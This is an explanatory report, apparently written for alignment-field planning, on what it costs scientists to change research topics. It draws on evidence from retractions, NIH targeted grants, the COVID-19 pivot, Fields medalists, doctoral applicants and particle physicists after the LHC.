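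Reputation seems to be at least part of the reason. When a retraction left no usable result, related papers lost 7.8% of their citations relative to the comparison papers if the retracted authors had deliberately deceived readers, and none on average if they had made an honest mistake. The evidence for no loss after honest mistakes is weak, because the margin of error includes a fall of about 6%. Fraud could also make people suspect that honest work on the topic yields little, or that more fraud remains undiscovered.

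A comparison of academic and company scientists supports the same conclusion. Both groups cut their citations to the retracted papers equally sharply. But academics also cited the related papers about 5% less, while company scientists, who presumably worry less about academic standing, cited them almost as often as before.

Reporting an error seems to protect the researchers who made it as well. In *The Retraction Penalty*, Lu, Jin and colleagues (2013) found that after a retraction, citations to each of an author's earlier papers fell by an average of 6.9% a year. They found no such loss when the authors had reported the error themselves.

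### Retractions and failed methods

Most retractions involve misconduct rather than honest error. *Retractions in Rheumatology* covered 381 retracted papers, of which 75% involved some form of misconduct and 15% involved only data errors. The reason for a retraction can have little to do with whether the result is true. In the sample Azoulay and colleagues used, 202 of the 1,104 retractions were for reasons such as plagiarism or duplicate publication, which left the findings intact, and papers related to those 202 lost no citations. Hill and colleagues did not separate retractions by reason, so some of their affected researchers probably had no scientific reason to change topics. If so, the average move and the average loss in their study would both be smaller than among researchers whose source was wrong.

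A negative result about a method usually doesn't lead journals to retract earlier papers about it. The Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE) advises against retraction when a paper's main findings are still reliable and a correction would be enough. For example, a team might report that a tool found certain patterns in a neural network, and a later test might show that a simpler tool finds them better. The first report would still be accurate, so an editor would have no reason to retract it, but researchers would have less reason to keep working with the tool.

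The team's members should therefore face less stigma than researchers near a fraud, but they may have far more to lose. Someone who cited a retracted paper once or twice can often find another source, while someone who has spent three years on a method may have built most of their skills and unfinished projects around it. A loss of 0.4 points among people who had only cited a paper is weak evidence of what happens to people whose main method fails.

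The psychology test is a closer match because a failed replication does not imply misconduct. But its 843 researchers had also only cited the studies that failed to replicate, and Hill and colleagues again excluded the people who ran those studies.

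## Grants and a pandemic: drawing scientists to a new topic

Funders and emergencies can draw researchers to a topic, whereas a retraction drives them away. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder of American biomedical research, reserves money for topics it wants more people to study. In 2020, COVID-19 gave scientists in many fields the same urgent problem to work on.

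### How the NIH asks for research

Most applicants to the NIH propose whatever research they like and compete in an open round. The agency also issues Requests for Applications, which describe the research it wants and state how much money is set aside. In *The Elasticity of Science* (2020), the economist Kyle Myers used these targeted calls to estimate what it costs to change a scientist's direction.

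Some calls begin with members of Congress, who ask for work on particular diseases. NIH staff usually broaden these requests. After the Zika outbreak of 2016–17, for example, the agency asked for a Zika vaccine in a call that also covered many other viruses and drug-resistant bacteria. The other main origin is NIH staff themselves, who use calls to fill gaps in what the agency funds. Thomas Insel, who directed its mental health institute, wrote that one purpose was to "open up fields that have been relatively neglected".

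The second origin could distort the estimate. If scientists neglect a topic because it is dull or unpromising, they will want more money to work on it than they would want just for changing direction. Congress may have the opposite effect, since its members tend to name diseases where research looks promising.

### Scoring the distance between a call and a scientist

To measure how far a call lay from a scientist's earlier work, Myers compared the text of the call with the scientist's publications. The method is the one behind PubMed's "related articles" feature, which Azoulay and colleagues used to find the neighbours of retracted papers. It gives each topic *j* in a document *x* a weight, then multiplies the two documents' weights for each topic and adds up the results:

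*w*(*j*, *x*) = λ(*j*, *x*) × √(1/*f*(*j*))

Sim(*a*, *b*) = Σ *w*(*j*, *a*) × *w*(*j*, *b*)

Here *f* is how common the topic is across all documents, and λ grows with the number of times it appears in a given document. If λ is 1, a topic with a frequency of 0.01 has a weight of 10 in each document and adds 100 to the score if both mention it. A topic with a frequency of 0.25 has a weight of 2 and adds only 4. Sharing a rare topic such as dengue therefore makes two abstracts much more similar than sharing a common one such as cells.

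Myers illustrates the scale with a team that has just tested a Zika vaccine in rhesus monkeys. If the team moved about as far as a typical NIH applicant does, its next project would be a vaccine against SIV, the monkey relative of HIV, tested in the same species. A project one standard deviation closer to the Zika work would be a dengue vaccine, also in rhesus monkeys. One standard deviation further away would be a new method for tracking genetic changes in viruses. All of these projects are in virology, so a standard deviation is not a large change of topic.

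Myers could see which topics scientists were willing to take up before anyone knew how the work would turn out, because the data included grant applications, even unsuccessful ones, as well as published papers.

### From applications to a price

Myers paired each of roughly 140,000 potential applicants with each call, which made 20.2 million pairs, and recorded whether the scientist applied. On average about 5.5 in 10,000 did. The entry model, a standard tool for studying which firms enter a market, explains these decisions with an equation:

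chance of applying = α + σ × similarity + φ × purse + δ × expected competitors

The purse is the total money set aside for the call. Myers also adjusted for other features of the calls and for fixed differences between scientists. If a call moves one unit further from a scientist's earlier work, the chance of applying falls by σ. The purse has to grow by σ/φ to offset that, so this ratio measures the cost of switching topics.

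The equation includes competitors because a large purse attracts rivals, and a scientist who expects many rivals may stay away. Nobody recorded what scientists expected, so Myers estimated it by first running a regression that predicted each scientist's chance of applying from similarity, purse and the call's other features. For each scientist, Myers then added up the predictions for everyone else and included the total in a second regression. Including this total increased the estimated effect of a purse one standard deviation larger from 2.4 to 4.1 additional applications per 10,000 chances to apply.

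Similarity still had a much larger effect than money. An increase of one standard deviation in similarity raised the chance of applying by 17.5 in 10,000, over four times the effect of the same increase in money. Other measures of similarity gave ratios from about three to six. Most of the effect came from the scientists closest to a call. According to *Nudging science in new directions* (American Economic Association, 2020), being in the top 1% for similarity had about 100 times the effect of being at the 80th percentile.

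The study's best-known estimate is that moving a scientist by one standard deviation took a fourfold increase in funds, or an extra $1 million a year. It comes from the abstract of the 2018 working paper, reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science*. The published abstract mentions only "a substantial amount of funding", but Myers repeats the fourfold increase in the published article's online appendix. In the vaccine example, researchers who could propose the dengue study would need the prospect of about four times as much money to propose the SIV study instead.

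*The Economics of Science*, a set of lecture slides (Myers, 2024), gives the same result as an elasticity of about 0.1, meaning that 10% more expected funding reduces similarity by 1%. At that rate, a fourfold increase in funding, or a rise of 300%, reduces similarity by 30%. The American Council on Science and Health (ACSH) gives the same figure in its summary of the 2018 draft, describing the one-standard-deviation move as a field "30% less" similar. The calculation assumes that scientists respond to the third extra $300,000 as they do to the first, so the fourfold figure is better read as a rough sign that the increase must be large than as an exact amount.

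The price also combines the expense of new equipment, the time needed to learn a new topic, and the scientist's preference for some topics over others. A single piece of laboratory equipment can cost more than $100,000. In the application data, a virologist who would need three years of retraining looks the same as one who could start tomorrow but loves the old topic. A high price therefore doesn't imply that the scientist's work would suffer after the move.

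### What the targeted grants produced

First-year awards from targeted calls were about 9% larger than open awards in the same research area, and 22% larger when Myers compared awards to the same scientist. Applications to targeted calls were also more likely to succeed. If switching topics had no cost, scientists would apply to the targeted calls until these were no more rewarding than the open round. The remaining advantage is therefore further evidence that switching is costly, though it would also appear if scientists disliked something else about the calls.

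For the extra money, the NIH attracted scientists who went on to publish more. Before applying, applicants to both kinds of competition averaged about 17 papers as first or last author. Afterwards, those who had applied to targeted calls averaged 10.3 such papers and the others 9.0. These raw averages include applicants who did not win grants, so they point to a difference in who applied and not only to an effect of the grants. According to the published abstract, the extra cost of targeted research "may be more than offset" by the more productive scientists it attracts. Two years earlier, Myers had judged the costs and benefits of directed and undirected research to be about equal.

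The papers seem to have been no worse, either. With the fullest set of controls, winning either kind of grant raised the average impact factor of the journals a scientist published in (a measure of how often their articles are cited) by about 7%. The scientists made short moves and had picked calls that suited them, which may explain why this result differs from the pivot penalty. Out of 140,000 scientists, a call attracts the few who can adapt most easily. A funder that had to move a particular group couldn't count on the same result.

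Accounts differ on whether the winners stayed with their new topics. According to ACSH's summary of the 2018 draft, many returned to their main interests when the grant ended, but Myers calls the changes persistent in the 2024 slides. The slides are later and first-hand, so they probably deserve more weight. Myers also warns in them that the results apply to calls on the scale the NIH used at the time. A much bigger programme would run out of scientists whose work is close to the topic and have to recruit those whose work is less related.

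Other evidence also suggests that grants work largely by selecting people. In *Money, Time, and Grant Design*, Myers and Tham (2023) offered academics hypothetical grants with randomly varied terms and asked how each would change their research. Longer grants made tenured professors, but not researchers without tenure, more willing to take risks. Overall, a grant's terms affected who would seek it more than how the winners would work.

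Scientists also change topics when funding becomes harder to get. *Pivoting as an Adaptive Strategy to Geopolitical Tensions in U.S. Science* (2026) followed American scientists who had collaborated with colleagues in China and who found it harder to get funding as relations between the two countries worsened. Many changed topics. Those who stayed closest to their earlier work lost more funding, while those who moved away from it had lower citation impact. A pivot can evidently protect a researcher's funding while reducing their citations, though not all of the lower impact is due to the change of topic. Impact fell for the affected scientists as a group, and those who changed topics may have differed from the start.

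### The rush to COVID-19

No grant programme has moved scientists to a new topic on the scale of the pandemic. Hill and colleagues found that by May 2020, 4.5% of all new scientific papers were about COVID-19, a disease unknown six months earlier. These papers were also further from their authors' earlier work, with a median pivot size of 0.82, compared with 0.60 for other papers. The typical author was more like the crime statistician who took up forecasting than the specialist who had already studied a coronavirus in camels.

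Even so, most researchers did not switch to pandemic research. In *The pandemic and changes in early career researchers' career prospects*, a survey of 798 people, 71.8% had not changed focus, 23.2% had changed to do research related to the pandemic, and about 5% were already doing such research. Those without caring responsibilities were slightly more likely to have switched, at 25.5%, which suggests that switching required free time, among other things.

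Papers from 2020 had not had time to collect citations, so Hill and colleagues again judged them by their journals' past hit rates. A paper in a journal with a past hit rate of 10% got an expected hit rate of 10%. This measure also avoids a problem with citation counts during the pandemic, when so many people were writing about COVID-19 and citing one another that almost any early paper on it could collect many citations.

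The measure gives every paper in a journal the same score, so it can't detect when a newcomer's paper does worse than a specialist's in the same issue, which Hill and colleagues found to be common in older data. It also depends on editors, who may have accepted work on COVID-19 in 2020 that they would have rejected on any other subject.

By this measure, COVID-19 papers appeared in better journals than other papers with the same pivot size, but a large pivot largely offset this advantage. The topic's urgency and enormous readership did little to remove the disadvantage of being new to it. The expected hit rate for COVID-19 papers was 61% lower for the largest pivots than for the smallest, compared with a drop of about 70% across science as a whole, measured by actual citations.

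### Short moves and long ones

Together, the two cases suggest that grants draw few scientists, and only to nearby topics. An emergency can draw many more people and move them much further, though the average impact of their work falls. Text similarity and pivot size are different scales, so one distance cannot be converted into the other, but the difference is still clear. Myers estimates that moving from one monkey vaccine trial to another takes four times the funding, while in 2020 researchers moved from criminology to epidemiology within weeks, many presumably without a new grant.

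This comparison can't cleanly separate the effects of money and urgency. Lockdowns closed laboratories, so many researchers had less to give up by leaving their usual work. Journals also sped up review, and governments offered emergency funds. The NIH's calls, by contrast, were often for topics that scientists had already passed over. Still, the pandemic showed that researchers are able to move far from their usual topics. Much of the price in Myers's data must therefore reflect what they expect to gain or lose by moving, which can change quickly.

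The rush to COVID-19 may have been worthwhile despite its lower average impact. Suppose a researcher can write either a paper close to their earlier work or a distant one on the virus that is 61% less likely to be a hit. The distant paper has the greater expected value if a hit on the virus is worth more than 1/0.39, or about 2.6, times as much as a hit on the old topic. In the spring of 2020, a useful result on treatment or transmission could easily have been that valuable. Citation counts wouldn't reflect that extra value, because a hit counts the same whatever its topic.

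That reasoning gets weaker as more scientists join in. The first good forecast of hospital admissions was worth a great deal, but the two-hundredth was probably worth very little and still took up reviewers' time. An average over all the papers can't show when one more became less valuable than the work its author had put aside. A plausible guess is that society gained much more from the early pivots, and from those by people with a skill the specialists lacked, than from the rest.

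The researcher bears the penalty for switching topics, while everyone shares in whatever the research achieves. This is a reason to reward useful moves that look bad on a CV. *Nature* made a similar argument in an editorial on the pivot penalty. Academica's *We must address the "pivot penalty" that affects researchers exploring new fields* reports that the journal wants a willingness to explore new fields to be "incentivized, encouraged, and celebrated".

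Making it easier to switch topics would have a drawback, though. In the 2024 slides, Myers describes a model by the economist Daron Acemoglu in which scientists divide their time between a technology that sells now and one that might sell later. Suppose there is a 20% chance that demand will shift to the second technology, and a 50% chance that a rival will by then have overtaken whoever improves it. An improvement raises its quality from 1 to 1.5, so the scientist who makes it has an expected return of 0.2 × 0.5 × 1.5, or 0.15. Society also benefits if a rival builds on the improvement and raises the quality to 1.5 × 1.5, or 2.25. That adds 0.2 × 0.5 × 2.25, or 0.225, for a total of 0.375, which is two and a half times the scientist's return. The gap is smaller for the technology that already sells, so scientists put too little effort into the one that might sell later.

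Switching costs counteract this by keeping some people in fields that are out of fashion. If every virologist could have moved freely to whatever was popular in 2019, there might have been fewer coronavirus specialists to call on in 2020. The best switching cost is therefore probably above zero, but we don't know how the actual cost compares. Myers lists this question as a thesis someone should write.

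## Fields medalists and doctoral applicants: the time it takes to learn a new field

Myers's estimate of what it costs to move a scientist to a new topic combines retraining with equipment and personal taste. Retraining is easier to isolate in mathematics, because mathematicians who change field seldom need a new laboratory. Winners of the Fields Medal, the most prestigious prize in mathematics, often take up unfamiliar fields after they win. Their publication records give an idea of how much longer a paper takes when its author has to learn new techniques. Doctoral applicants who switch subjects allow a comparison with people at the start of their careers.

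### Medalists and near-winners

Every four years the Fields Medal goes to between two and four mathematicians under 40. Its founder, John Charles Fields, meant it partly to encourage the winners to achieve more. The economists Borjas and Doran (2013), in *Prizes and Productivity*, tested whether it does by comparing 47 medalists with 43 contenders who had done similarly admired work but never won. (The *Journal of Human Resources* published the final version in 2015.) They chose the contenders from the winners of six other major mathematics prizes, keeping the half whose work from their years of eligibility for the medal had drawn the most citations per year. They treated the year of each contender's last chance at the medal as that person's "medal year".

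The comparison is fair only if luck helped decide who won, and it often did. Oded Schramm would almost certainly have won a medal in 2002 if he had not been three weeks too old. Harish-Chandra did not win in 1958 because one committee member associated him and another candidate, René Thom, with the same French school of mathematics and refused to honour it twice.

Medalists and contenders both published three to four papers a year until the medal year. Afterwards, the medalists published about 1.4 fewer papers a year than the contenders' record would predict. Their papers also drew about 11 fewer citations each, and their average citations per paper in a given year were 7.5 percentage points less likely to rank in the top 0.5% of mathematics.

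Kollár, a mathematician who sat on the 2014 medal committee, doubts part of this comparison. He points out in *Is There a Curse of the Fields Medal?* that two of the six prizes, the Abel and the Wolf, usually go to people well over 40 and probably reward work done after that age. Some contenders may therefore be in the sample because they did not slow down. When Borjas and Doran left out the Abel and Wolf winners, the medalists' relative fall in output shrank from 1.4 papers a year to 0.9. They found a fall of about one paper when they instead compared the medalists with mathematicians who had given main lectures at the field's largest congress. The decline seems real, though the original estimate is probably somewhat too high.

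### Leaving the comfort zone

Borjas and Doran suspected that the medalists were spending some of their time learning new fields. The American Mathematical Society sorts papers into 73 fields, some of them so closely related that moving from one to another can mean very little change in topic. To find out which fields were related, Borjas and Doran calculated what share of each field's references went to every other field. In papers on partial differential equations, for instance, 72% of references were to work in that field, global analysis or fluid mechanics, and none were to K-theory, a branch of algebra. In a typical field, about 93% of references went to 15 fields.

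A mathematician's comfort zone was the two fields in which they had published most before the medal year, plus the 15 fields closest to each. It could cover up to 30 of the 73 fields, so a paper outside it was on a subject that the mathematician's earlier fields rarely cited. Before the medal year, about 5% of papers by both medalists and contenders fell outside the comfort zone. Afterwards, the share rose to 25% for medalists and 10% for contenders. After adjustment for age, calendar year and fixed differences between individuals, the share rose 16 percentage points more for medalists than for contenders, or 21 points more when the comfort zone was based on one main field instead of two.

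Borjas and Doran measured the delay from these moves by looking at the time between a mathematician's consecutive papers. The gap was two to three months longer (0.16 to 0.23 years) when the next paper fell outside the comfort zone. For someone who publishes four papers a year, or one every three months on average, an unfamiliar paper therefore took nearly twice as long as usual. The delay was about the same for contenders, which suggests that it came from the unfamiliar subject and not from the distractions of winning a medal.

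They then estimated how much of the fall in output came from learning new fields:

- The medal raised the share of papers outside the comfort zone by about 0.15. At four papers a year, that is 0.15 × 4 = 0.6 extra unfamiliar papers a year.
- Each took about 0.2 years longer, so they used up 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12 years, or 12% of the medalist's time.
- One of their regressions put the fall in output at 24%, so the time spent on unfamiliar fields would account for half of it.

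The estimate of one half depends on measuring the decline as 24%. That figure leaves out years in which a mathematician published nothing, and such years became more common among medalists. Counting them makes the decline 1.4 papers a year, or about 34% of four papers. The same 12% would then account for only about a third of the decline.

The 0.2 years is also an uncertain measure of retraining. It averages over every paper outside the comfort zone, including an author's tenth paper on a subject that was new to them a decade earlier. The first paper presumably took longer. The gap misses learning that happens alongside other work. A topologist who studied biology for two years while finishing several topology papers might publish a first biology paper three months after the last of them. On the other hand, some mathematicians may have gone a long time without publishing because they had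 run out of ideas in their old field, and switched fields as a result.

Other demands on medalists' time probably explain much of the remaining decline. Cédric Villani, who won in 2010, blamed the constant invitations to juries, ceremonies and television programmes. Medalists might also hold back papers that seem unworthy of a medalist, but Kollár notes that this would not explain why the papers they did publish were cited less.

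### Smale, Mumford and Thom

An exceptional mathematician who enters a neglected area may contribute more there than by writing another paper in the old one, and Borjas and Doran do not conclude that the medalists should have stayed in their original fields. Stephen Smale won the medal after solving a famous problem about many-dimensional shapes, then turned to oscillators such as pendulums and springs. A young physicist thought this absurd, because physics students learn about oscillators early. Smale's work became part of the mathematical foundation of chaos theory. David Mumford moved from algebraic geometry to the mathematics of vision, and René Thom developed catastrophe theory, which describes how gradual changes can produce sudden jumps.

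Three famous successes can't show that the typical move was worthwhile. Kollár observes that the study doesn't investigate how well the changes of field turned out, and that these mathematicians would also have done first-rate work if they had stayed in their original fields. The citation data would be a poor measure of whether the moves were worthwhile, because they come from a limited set of journals centred on mathematics. If biologists or economists made good use of a medalist's new work, the counts would probably miss much of that use.

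Nobel laureates also tend to change topic after their prize. Li, Yin and colleagues (2020), in *Scientific elite revisited*, traced the careers of 545 laureates in physics, chemistry and medicine. They repeatedly picked one paper from the four years before a laureate's prize and one from the four years after. The two papers were on the same topic 36.8% of the time, compared with 45.2% around a randomly chosen year. The number of papers laureates published did not change significantly after the prize. The average impact of their papers fell by 11.1% in the first year after the prize, but returned to its prize-year level by the fourth.

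One possible reason for the difference is that many laureates lead laboratories, where colleagues can share the learning and keep publishing. Laureates wrote a larger share of their papers with others after the prize, which fits this explanation. However, Li and colleagues warn that the change of topic and the dip in impact, which happened at about the same time, may have separate causes.

### Mathematicians whose fields became crowded

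Medalists are free to change fields, whereas other researchers may move because staying has become less rewarding. Borjas and Doran (2015, *Cognitive Mobility*) studied such moves after the collapse of the Soviet Union, the same event that Agrawal and colleagues used to study teamwork. More than 1,000 Soviet mathematicians emigrated after 1992, about a third of them to the United States, and they were concentrated in fields such as differential equations. American mathematicians who had begun their careers in the ten main Soviet fields began to leave them. The chance that one of their papers fell outside those fields rose by about 12 percentage points, relative to the rate at which other Americans switched in the opposite direction. New researchers also increasingly avoided the crowded fields. The most prolific 1% hardly moved, perhaps because they gained the most from having Soviet experts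 nearby. Specialists therefore do leave a topic when its returns fall, although those still doing well in it may stay.

### Changing subject before a doctorate

Doctoral applicants who change subject leave few research skills behind. *The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots* covers 171,347 applications to doctoral programmes at a large American public university between 2013 and 2023. In 38.5% of them, the applicant's last degree was in a different subject from the programme.

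The researchers measured the size of each change using published estimates of how far apart subjects are, based on the words in about ten million abstracts. The scale runs from 0 to 1. A move from computer hardware to theoretical computer science scored 0.07, one from physics to astronomy 0.32, and one from psychology to neuroscience 0.64. The average change was 0.305, about as large as moving from physics to astronomy.

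Applicants who changed subject by that much were 5.3% less likely to be admitted, a difference of 0.80 percentage points on an acceptance rate of 15%. A grade average 0.06 points lower on a four-point scale has about the same effect. The 0.80 figure adjusts for grades, test scores, research experience and several other differences. The unadjusted gap was larger, about 1.3 percentage points, partly because applicants who changed subject already had lower grades.

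Selection could explain some of the remaining gap, so the researchers also looked at people who had applied to several programmes in the same year. Programmes further from an applicant's last degree again seemed less likely to admit them, by a similar amount. But there were only 9,575 such applications, and the difference on the main measure of distance could be due to chance.

Among students who enrolled, an average change of subject was associated with a 10.7% lower rate of graduation at any given time. If 20% of the students still in a programme would normally graduate in a particular year, about 18% would do so among those who had made an average change of subject. This doesn't mean that 10.7% fewer of them ever graduate, and the rate alone doesn't show how many took longer and how many left without a degree. The estimate is imprecise, with a margin of error from about 1% to 19%.

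Slower graduation is consistent with students having to catch up on basic courses, but the study can't establish that this is the cause. A taste for novelty, for example, might lead someone both to change subject and to leave a programme early. Admissions decisions may also hide some of how hard it is to switch. If committees are good at picking students who will finish, the switchers they rejected would have struggled more than the ones they admitted.

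The students who changed subject had no measurable disadvantage in early publications or citations. They were also no more likely to be among the top fifth of their year in citations, so there is little sign that changing subject leads to exceptional success for a few students. There was a hint of an advantage in the number of papers, but only on one of three measures. The publication data are rough. The researchers matched students to a database by name and counted the 28% they could not find as having published nothing. They also counted every article or conference paper from the year of enrolment onwards, including any on a student's old subject. The study could easily have missed a modest loss of output in the new subject.

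A recommendation from someone in the new field may reduce the disadvantage in admissions. An average change of subject was associated with a chance of admission 1.07 percentage points lower for applicants without such a recommender, and 0.27 points lower for those with one. This finding is tentative because, on the study's main measure of distance between subjects, the difference between the two groups could be due to chance. The difference was clearer on two alternative measures, one that recorded only whether the subject had changed and one based on how often applicants made each change.

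The letter might work by reassuring the committee that the applicant is serious. It might also simply identify applicants who have less to learn because they have already taken courses or done research in the new field. Early contact with the field would be useful in both cases. Mentors in alignment training programmes might help newcomers in the same two ways. But if the second explanation is right, a letter from someone who barely knew the applicant would do little good.

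### Retraining in mid-career

Most researchers who have to change topic are neither medalists nor students. Medalists probably learn new mathematics faster than most people, so the two to three months they needed may underestimate the time an ordinary researcher would take. But they also have secure jobs and can take as long as they like over a paper, which could make the figure too high. The National Bureau of Economic Research summary *Prizes and Productivity* (2014) adds that mathematicians typically need no expensive infrastructure. A biologist might have to learn a new method and also raise money for a laboratory to use it in.

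The study of crowded fields gives a better estimate for ordinary mathematicians. Borjas and Doran divided mathematics into two groups, the ten main Soviet fields and the rest, and looked at the first paper each American published outside their original group. Before 1992, the gap before that paper was about nine months longer than the gap before the same person's other papers. This delay is much longer than the medalists', partly because it covers only first papers and partly because ordinary mathematicians publish less often, with a typical gap of about a year. Relative to their usual pace, they were delayed about as much as the medalists were.

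After 1992, the delay grew to about two years for mathematicians leaving the Soviet fields. It grew much less for those moving the other way, to a little over one year. Borjas and Doran suggest that congestion may be the reason, since many people were trying to leave the same narrow areas at once. They also warn that the gap in publishing may have come before the decision to move. Competition may have made it harder to publish in the crowded fields, and mathematicians who had gone a long time without a paper may then have looked for another field. Either way, this is closer to the situation after a negative result than anything in the medalists' careers, because a whole group loses its reason to stay at the same time. The delay was shorter for mathematicians who had published more before 1992, so an average may understate the difficulty for a researcher with few publications.

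The doctoral applicants are useful mainly as evidence that changing fields can set back even people with no established expertise to abandon. They can't show how much an experienced researcher loses by leaving such expertise behind, or how much general skill, such as designing a study or writing a paper, that researcher would bring to the new topic.

Doctoral students also have several years set aside for learning, with courses and a supervisor to help them. Mid-career researchers usually have to retrain while meeting the deadlines of a job or grant. If one needed an extra nine months to produce a first paper in a new field, as the mathematicians did before 1992, the delay would take up more than a third of a two-year grant.

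## Particle physicists after the Large Hadron Collider found nothing beyond the standard theory

When the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) started up in 2010, many physicists hoped it would reveal new kinds of particles. It collides protons about a billion times a second in a 27-kilometre ring near Geneva. Physicists used it to discover the Higgs boson, which the Standard Model, the established theory of particles, had predicted. By January 2025 they had found no evidence of anything the Standard Model did not predict. The collider kept running, so the field did not collapse, but its theorists had to decide whether to continue the same research.

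Many of the hopes rested on supersymmetry, a theory in which every known particle has an undiscovered partner. Phenomenologists, who work out what theories imply for experiments, wanted to know where to look for these partners. More abstract theorists wanted the theory to help unify the fundamental forces and explain gravity at the quantum level. Gautheron argues in *Social dilemmas in science* that the failure to find the partners does not by itself undermine the theorists' aim. Theorists also relied little on experiments. About 1% of the references in theory papers from 2001 to 2019 were to experimental papers, compared with 15% in phenomenology papers. The same negative result can therefore devalue a phenomenologist's work while barely affecting a theorist's, even if both use the same theory.

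Physicists also had other topics to move to. Astronomers first detected gravitational waves in 2015, and other teams were making more precise measurements of the radiation left over from the early universe. Experiments deep underground were searching for dark matter, the unseen material that would explain several astronomical observations. Physicists who moved to these topics may have done so more because of the new experiments than because of the LHC's results.

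### Tracing attention from old topics to new ones

Gautheron compared what physicists wrote about in 2000–2009 with what they wrote about in 2015–2019. The published study follows 2,108 physicists and uses the abstracts of 186,162 papers.

Gautheron first reduced the titles and abstracts to a vocabulary of 4,751 terms of one to three words, such as "neutrino mass". A topic model, a program that groups terms by how they occur together, then produced 20 topics. Gautheron discarded five that consisted of general words like "approach" and kept 15, including neutrinos, dark matter, black holes and collider physics. The program assigned each term in an abstract to a topic based partly on the rest of the abstract, so the same term could count towards neutrinos in one paper and dark matter in another. This made it possible to see when physicists put old knowledge to a new use.

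The share of a physicist's terms that belonged to each topic shows how they divided their attention. Suppose that 60% of someone's early terms were about neutrinos and 40% about colliders. If half of the attention to neutrinos moves to dark matter and the rest stays put, the later shares are 30% neutrinos, 30% dark matter and 40% colliders. In general, the expected later share of topic *k′* is

*y*(*k′*) = Σ *x*(*k*) × θ(*k*, *k′*)

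where *x*(*k*) is the early share of topic *k*, θ(*k*, *k′*) is the fraction of it that moves to *k′*, and the sum runs over all the early topics.

One person's record isn't enough to determine which old topic their attention to a new one came from. If half of a physicist's attention to neutrinos moved directly to dark matter, the later shares would be the same as if that half had moved to colliders and an equal amount had moved from colliders to dark matter. The model therefore estimates an average pattern for the whole group and lets individuals depart from it. For example, if attention to dark matter grows mainly among former neutrino physicists, a direct move from neutrinos is more likely.

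Gautheron also gave each physicist a change score:

change = ½ Σ |*y*(*k*) − *x*(*k*)|

It is 0 if the shares stay the same and 1 if none of the early topics remain. The physicist in the example scores 0.3, which is fairly typical, since half of the group scored between 0.21 and 0.40. Some of that is noise, because no two sets of abstracts contain exactly the same mix of terms.

Most topics kept most of their researchers' attention. The clearest change was that attention to dark matter doubled, mainly at the expense of neutrinos and the "electroweak sector". The LHC's results probably hurt the electroweak topic most, since its characteristic terms include the Higgs boson, supersymmetric models and the hypothetical partner particles. Attention also shifted from string theory to black holes and to research on mathematical equivalences between theories with and without gravity. The physicist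 Peter Woit, whom Gautheron quotes, complained in 2022 that string theorists had almost stopped doing string theory, though they kept the name.

Collider physicists changed their research least, with an average score 24% below everyone else's. They largely calculate what happens in a collision. Physicists need those calculations whether or not new particles turn up, and the LHC still has years of data to collect.

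The timing of these shifts makes them hard to attribute to the negative result. They were gradual, and the LHC ran well below its intended energy until 2015, so many physicists could reasonably have hoped for new particles during part of the later period. There is also no comparison group of physicists unaffected by the LHC's results. Physicists usually change topics gradually, and some of these shifts would probably have happened even if the collider had found supersymmetry.

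Gautheron included only physicists who kept publishing, which leaves out people who left the field, such as postdocs who couldn't find another job. The typical physicist in the study had published their first paper 23 years before 2015. Gautheron also excluded purely experimental papers, because they often have thousands of authors and reveal little about what any one of them knows. The results therefore describe established theorists and phenomenologists who stayed in the field.

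### Conversion, layering and displacement

Gautheron distinguishes three ways of changing topic, with names borrowed from research on how institutions adapt. In conversion, researchers apply what they already know to a new question. One physicist in the study began with neutrinos from supernovae (exploding stars) and moved to dark matter. If dark matter particles destroy one another, they may produce gamma rays and neutrinos that a detector on Earth could pick up. Someone who understood neutrinos from space could therefore use that knowledge to look for dark matter.

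A second physicist, whom Gautheron describes in a draft from January 2024, wrote a doctoral thesis on neutrinos from the Sun. This physicist and the first made the most abrupt moves from neutrinos to dark matter in the group. The second physicist's website still described the work as mostly about neutrinos and the force through which they interact. The move was large as measured by the count of terms, but it may not have felt large to the physicist.

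In layering, researchers add new knowledge to the old. For example, a neutrino theorist might learn how matter is distributed in galaxies in order to predict where signs of dark matter should be strongest. The theorist's earlier work on neutrinos remains useful but isn't enough for the new topic. In displacement, researchers replace a topic and use little of what they knew about it. A string theorist who switched to predicting the outcomes of proton collisions might no longer use the specialized geometry they had spent years on.

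Gautheron did not count how many moves were of each kind. But physicists spread their attention across more topics over time, and the average number of topics a paper drew on rose from 2.81 in 2000–2004 to 2.96 in 2015–2019. Both trends suggest that many physicists were combining old knowledge with new instead of replacing it.

### Moving a field with the least learning

If researchers' attention has to shift between topics, some arrangements of the moves require much less learning than others. Optimal transport is the mathematics of finding the arrangement that takes the least total effort. Gaspard Monge introduced it for moving piles of sand, and Leonid Kantorovich later refined it for economic planning.

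As an invented example, suppose that neutrino physics and string theory each lose ten people, while dark matter and black holes each gain ten. The table shows how many months of learning one person needs for each move.

| | To dark matter | To black holes |
|---|---|---|
| From neutrinos | 6 | 20 |
| From string theory | 24 | 8 |

If the neutrino physicists all go to dark matter and the string theorists to black holes, the total is 10 × 6 + 10 × 8 = 140 months. If the two groups swap destinations, it is 10 × 20 + 10 × 24 = 440 months. Any mixture falls in between, because each pair who trade places adds 30 months to the first total. Here the total is lowest when everyone moves to the nearest growing field.

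That rule can fail when too many people are near the same field. Suppose string theorists needed only 10 months to learn about dark matter and 12 to learn about black holes. Dark matter would then be the nearest field for everybody, but it has only ten places. If the neutrino physicists fill them, learning the new fields takes everyone a total of 60 + 120 = 180 months. If the string theorists fill them, it takes 100 + 200 = 300. The string theorists should move to black holes because that adds only two months for each of them, whereas it would add fourteen for each neutrino physicist.

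For real physicists, Gautheron knew roughly how attention had moved but not what the moves had cost. Gautheron therefore searched for costs that would make the observed moves close to the arrangement with the lowest total cost. Many sets of costs fit equally well. For instance, adding five months to every entry in the table would not change the best arrangement. Gautheron had to make assumptions about the costs to get a single answer.

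Gautheron then compared the inferred costs with cognitive distance, which is how little the knowledge used in one field overlaps with that used in another. He measured this distance as a "knowledge gap", the share of physicists with above-average expertise in one topic who lacked it in the other. If 40 out of 100 neutrino experts also had expertise in dark matter, the gap from neutrinos to dark matter would be 0.6. The inferred costs and the knowledge gap had a correlation of 0.76, so the gap accounted for about 58% of the variation in costs. The link was just as strong for moves between the first and second halves of the 2000s, before the LHC began operating. Physicists seem to have favored topics close to their existing expertise both before and after the LHC's disappointing results.

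The correlation may be somewhat too high. When estimating the moves and the costs, Gautheron allowed them to depend on how many physicists already had expertise in both topics. He estimated the strength of that influence from the data, but including it could still have pulled the estimated costs closer to the knowledge gap.

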